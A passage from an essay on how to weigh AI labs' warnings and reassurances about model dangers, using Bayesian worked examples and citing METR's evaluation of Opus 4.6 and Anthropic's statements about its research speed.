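Someone could object that these rules are biased, because if warnings count and reassurances don't, a lab's statements can raise alarm but never lower it.

The example with 100 models shows why this need not happen. The listener starts with a 20% estimate of danger. For 92 models the lab gives a reassurance, and the estimate falls to about 17%. For the other eight it says nothing, and the estimate rises to 50%. The 92 small reductions offset the eight large increases, so the average over all 100 models is still exactly 20%. Each reassurance has only a small effect because reassurances are common.

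The objection does apply to anyone who raises their estimate after each warning and never lowers it. If a warning is evidence of danger because labs give it more often when the danger is real, then the absence of a warning must be evidence of safety. Someone who would have been alarmed if METR had found that Opus 4.6 could automate research has to be somewhat reassured that METR didn't find this.

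A warning sometimes deserves a larger discount than a reassurance. Suppose a listener thinks a danger is 20% likely, and the lab would warn of it with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.6 if it were not, because alarm is good for business. The warning raises the listener's estimate to 25%. A reassurance that has survived an evaluator who exposes nine in ten false ones would cut the same 20% estimate to about 2%. If the two are independent, a listener who hears both should estimate about 3%.

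A reassurance is most likely to deserve more weight than a warning when a lab warns about a competitor's product, which does the lab no harm and may win it customers, while outsiders have tested the product and found it harmless. A specific reassurance also deserves more weight than a vague warning. For example, on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, METR's agreement that the risk was very low should outweigh any general statement by Amodei about the speed of AI progress.

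Motives can also conflict within a single reassurance. In August, three months before its shares began trading, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The statement is easier to believe because it made the company look less impressive to investors, but it also kept Anthropic further from the threshold in its own safety policy, which is a reason for doubt. Even with all its redactions, METR's measurement is more informative than any attempt to decide which motive was stronger.
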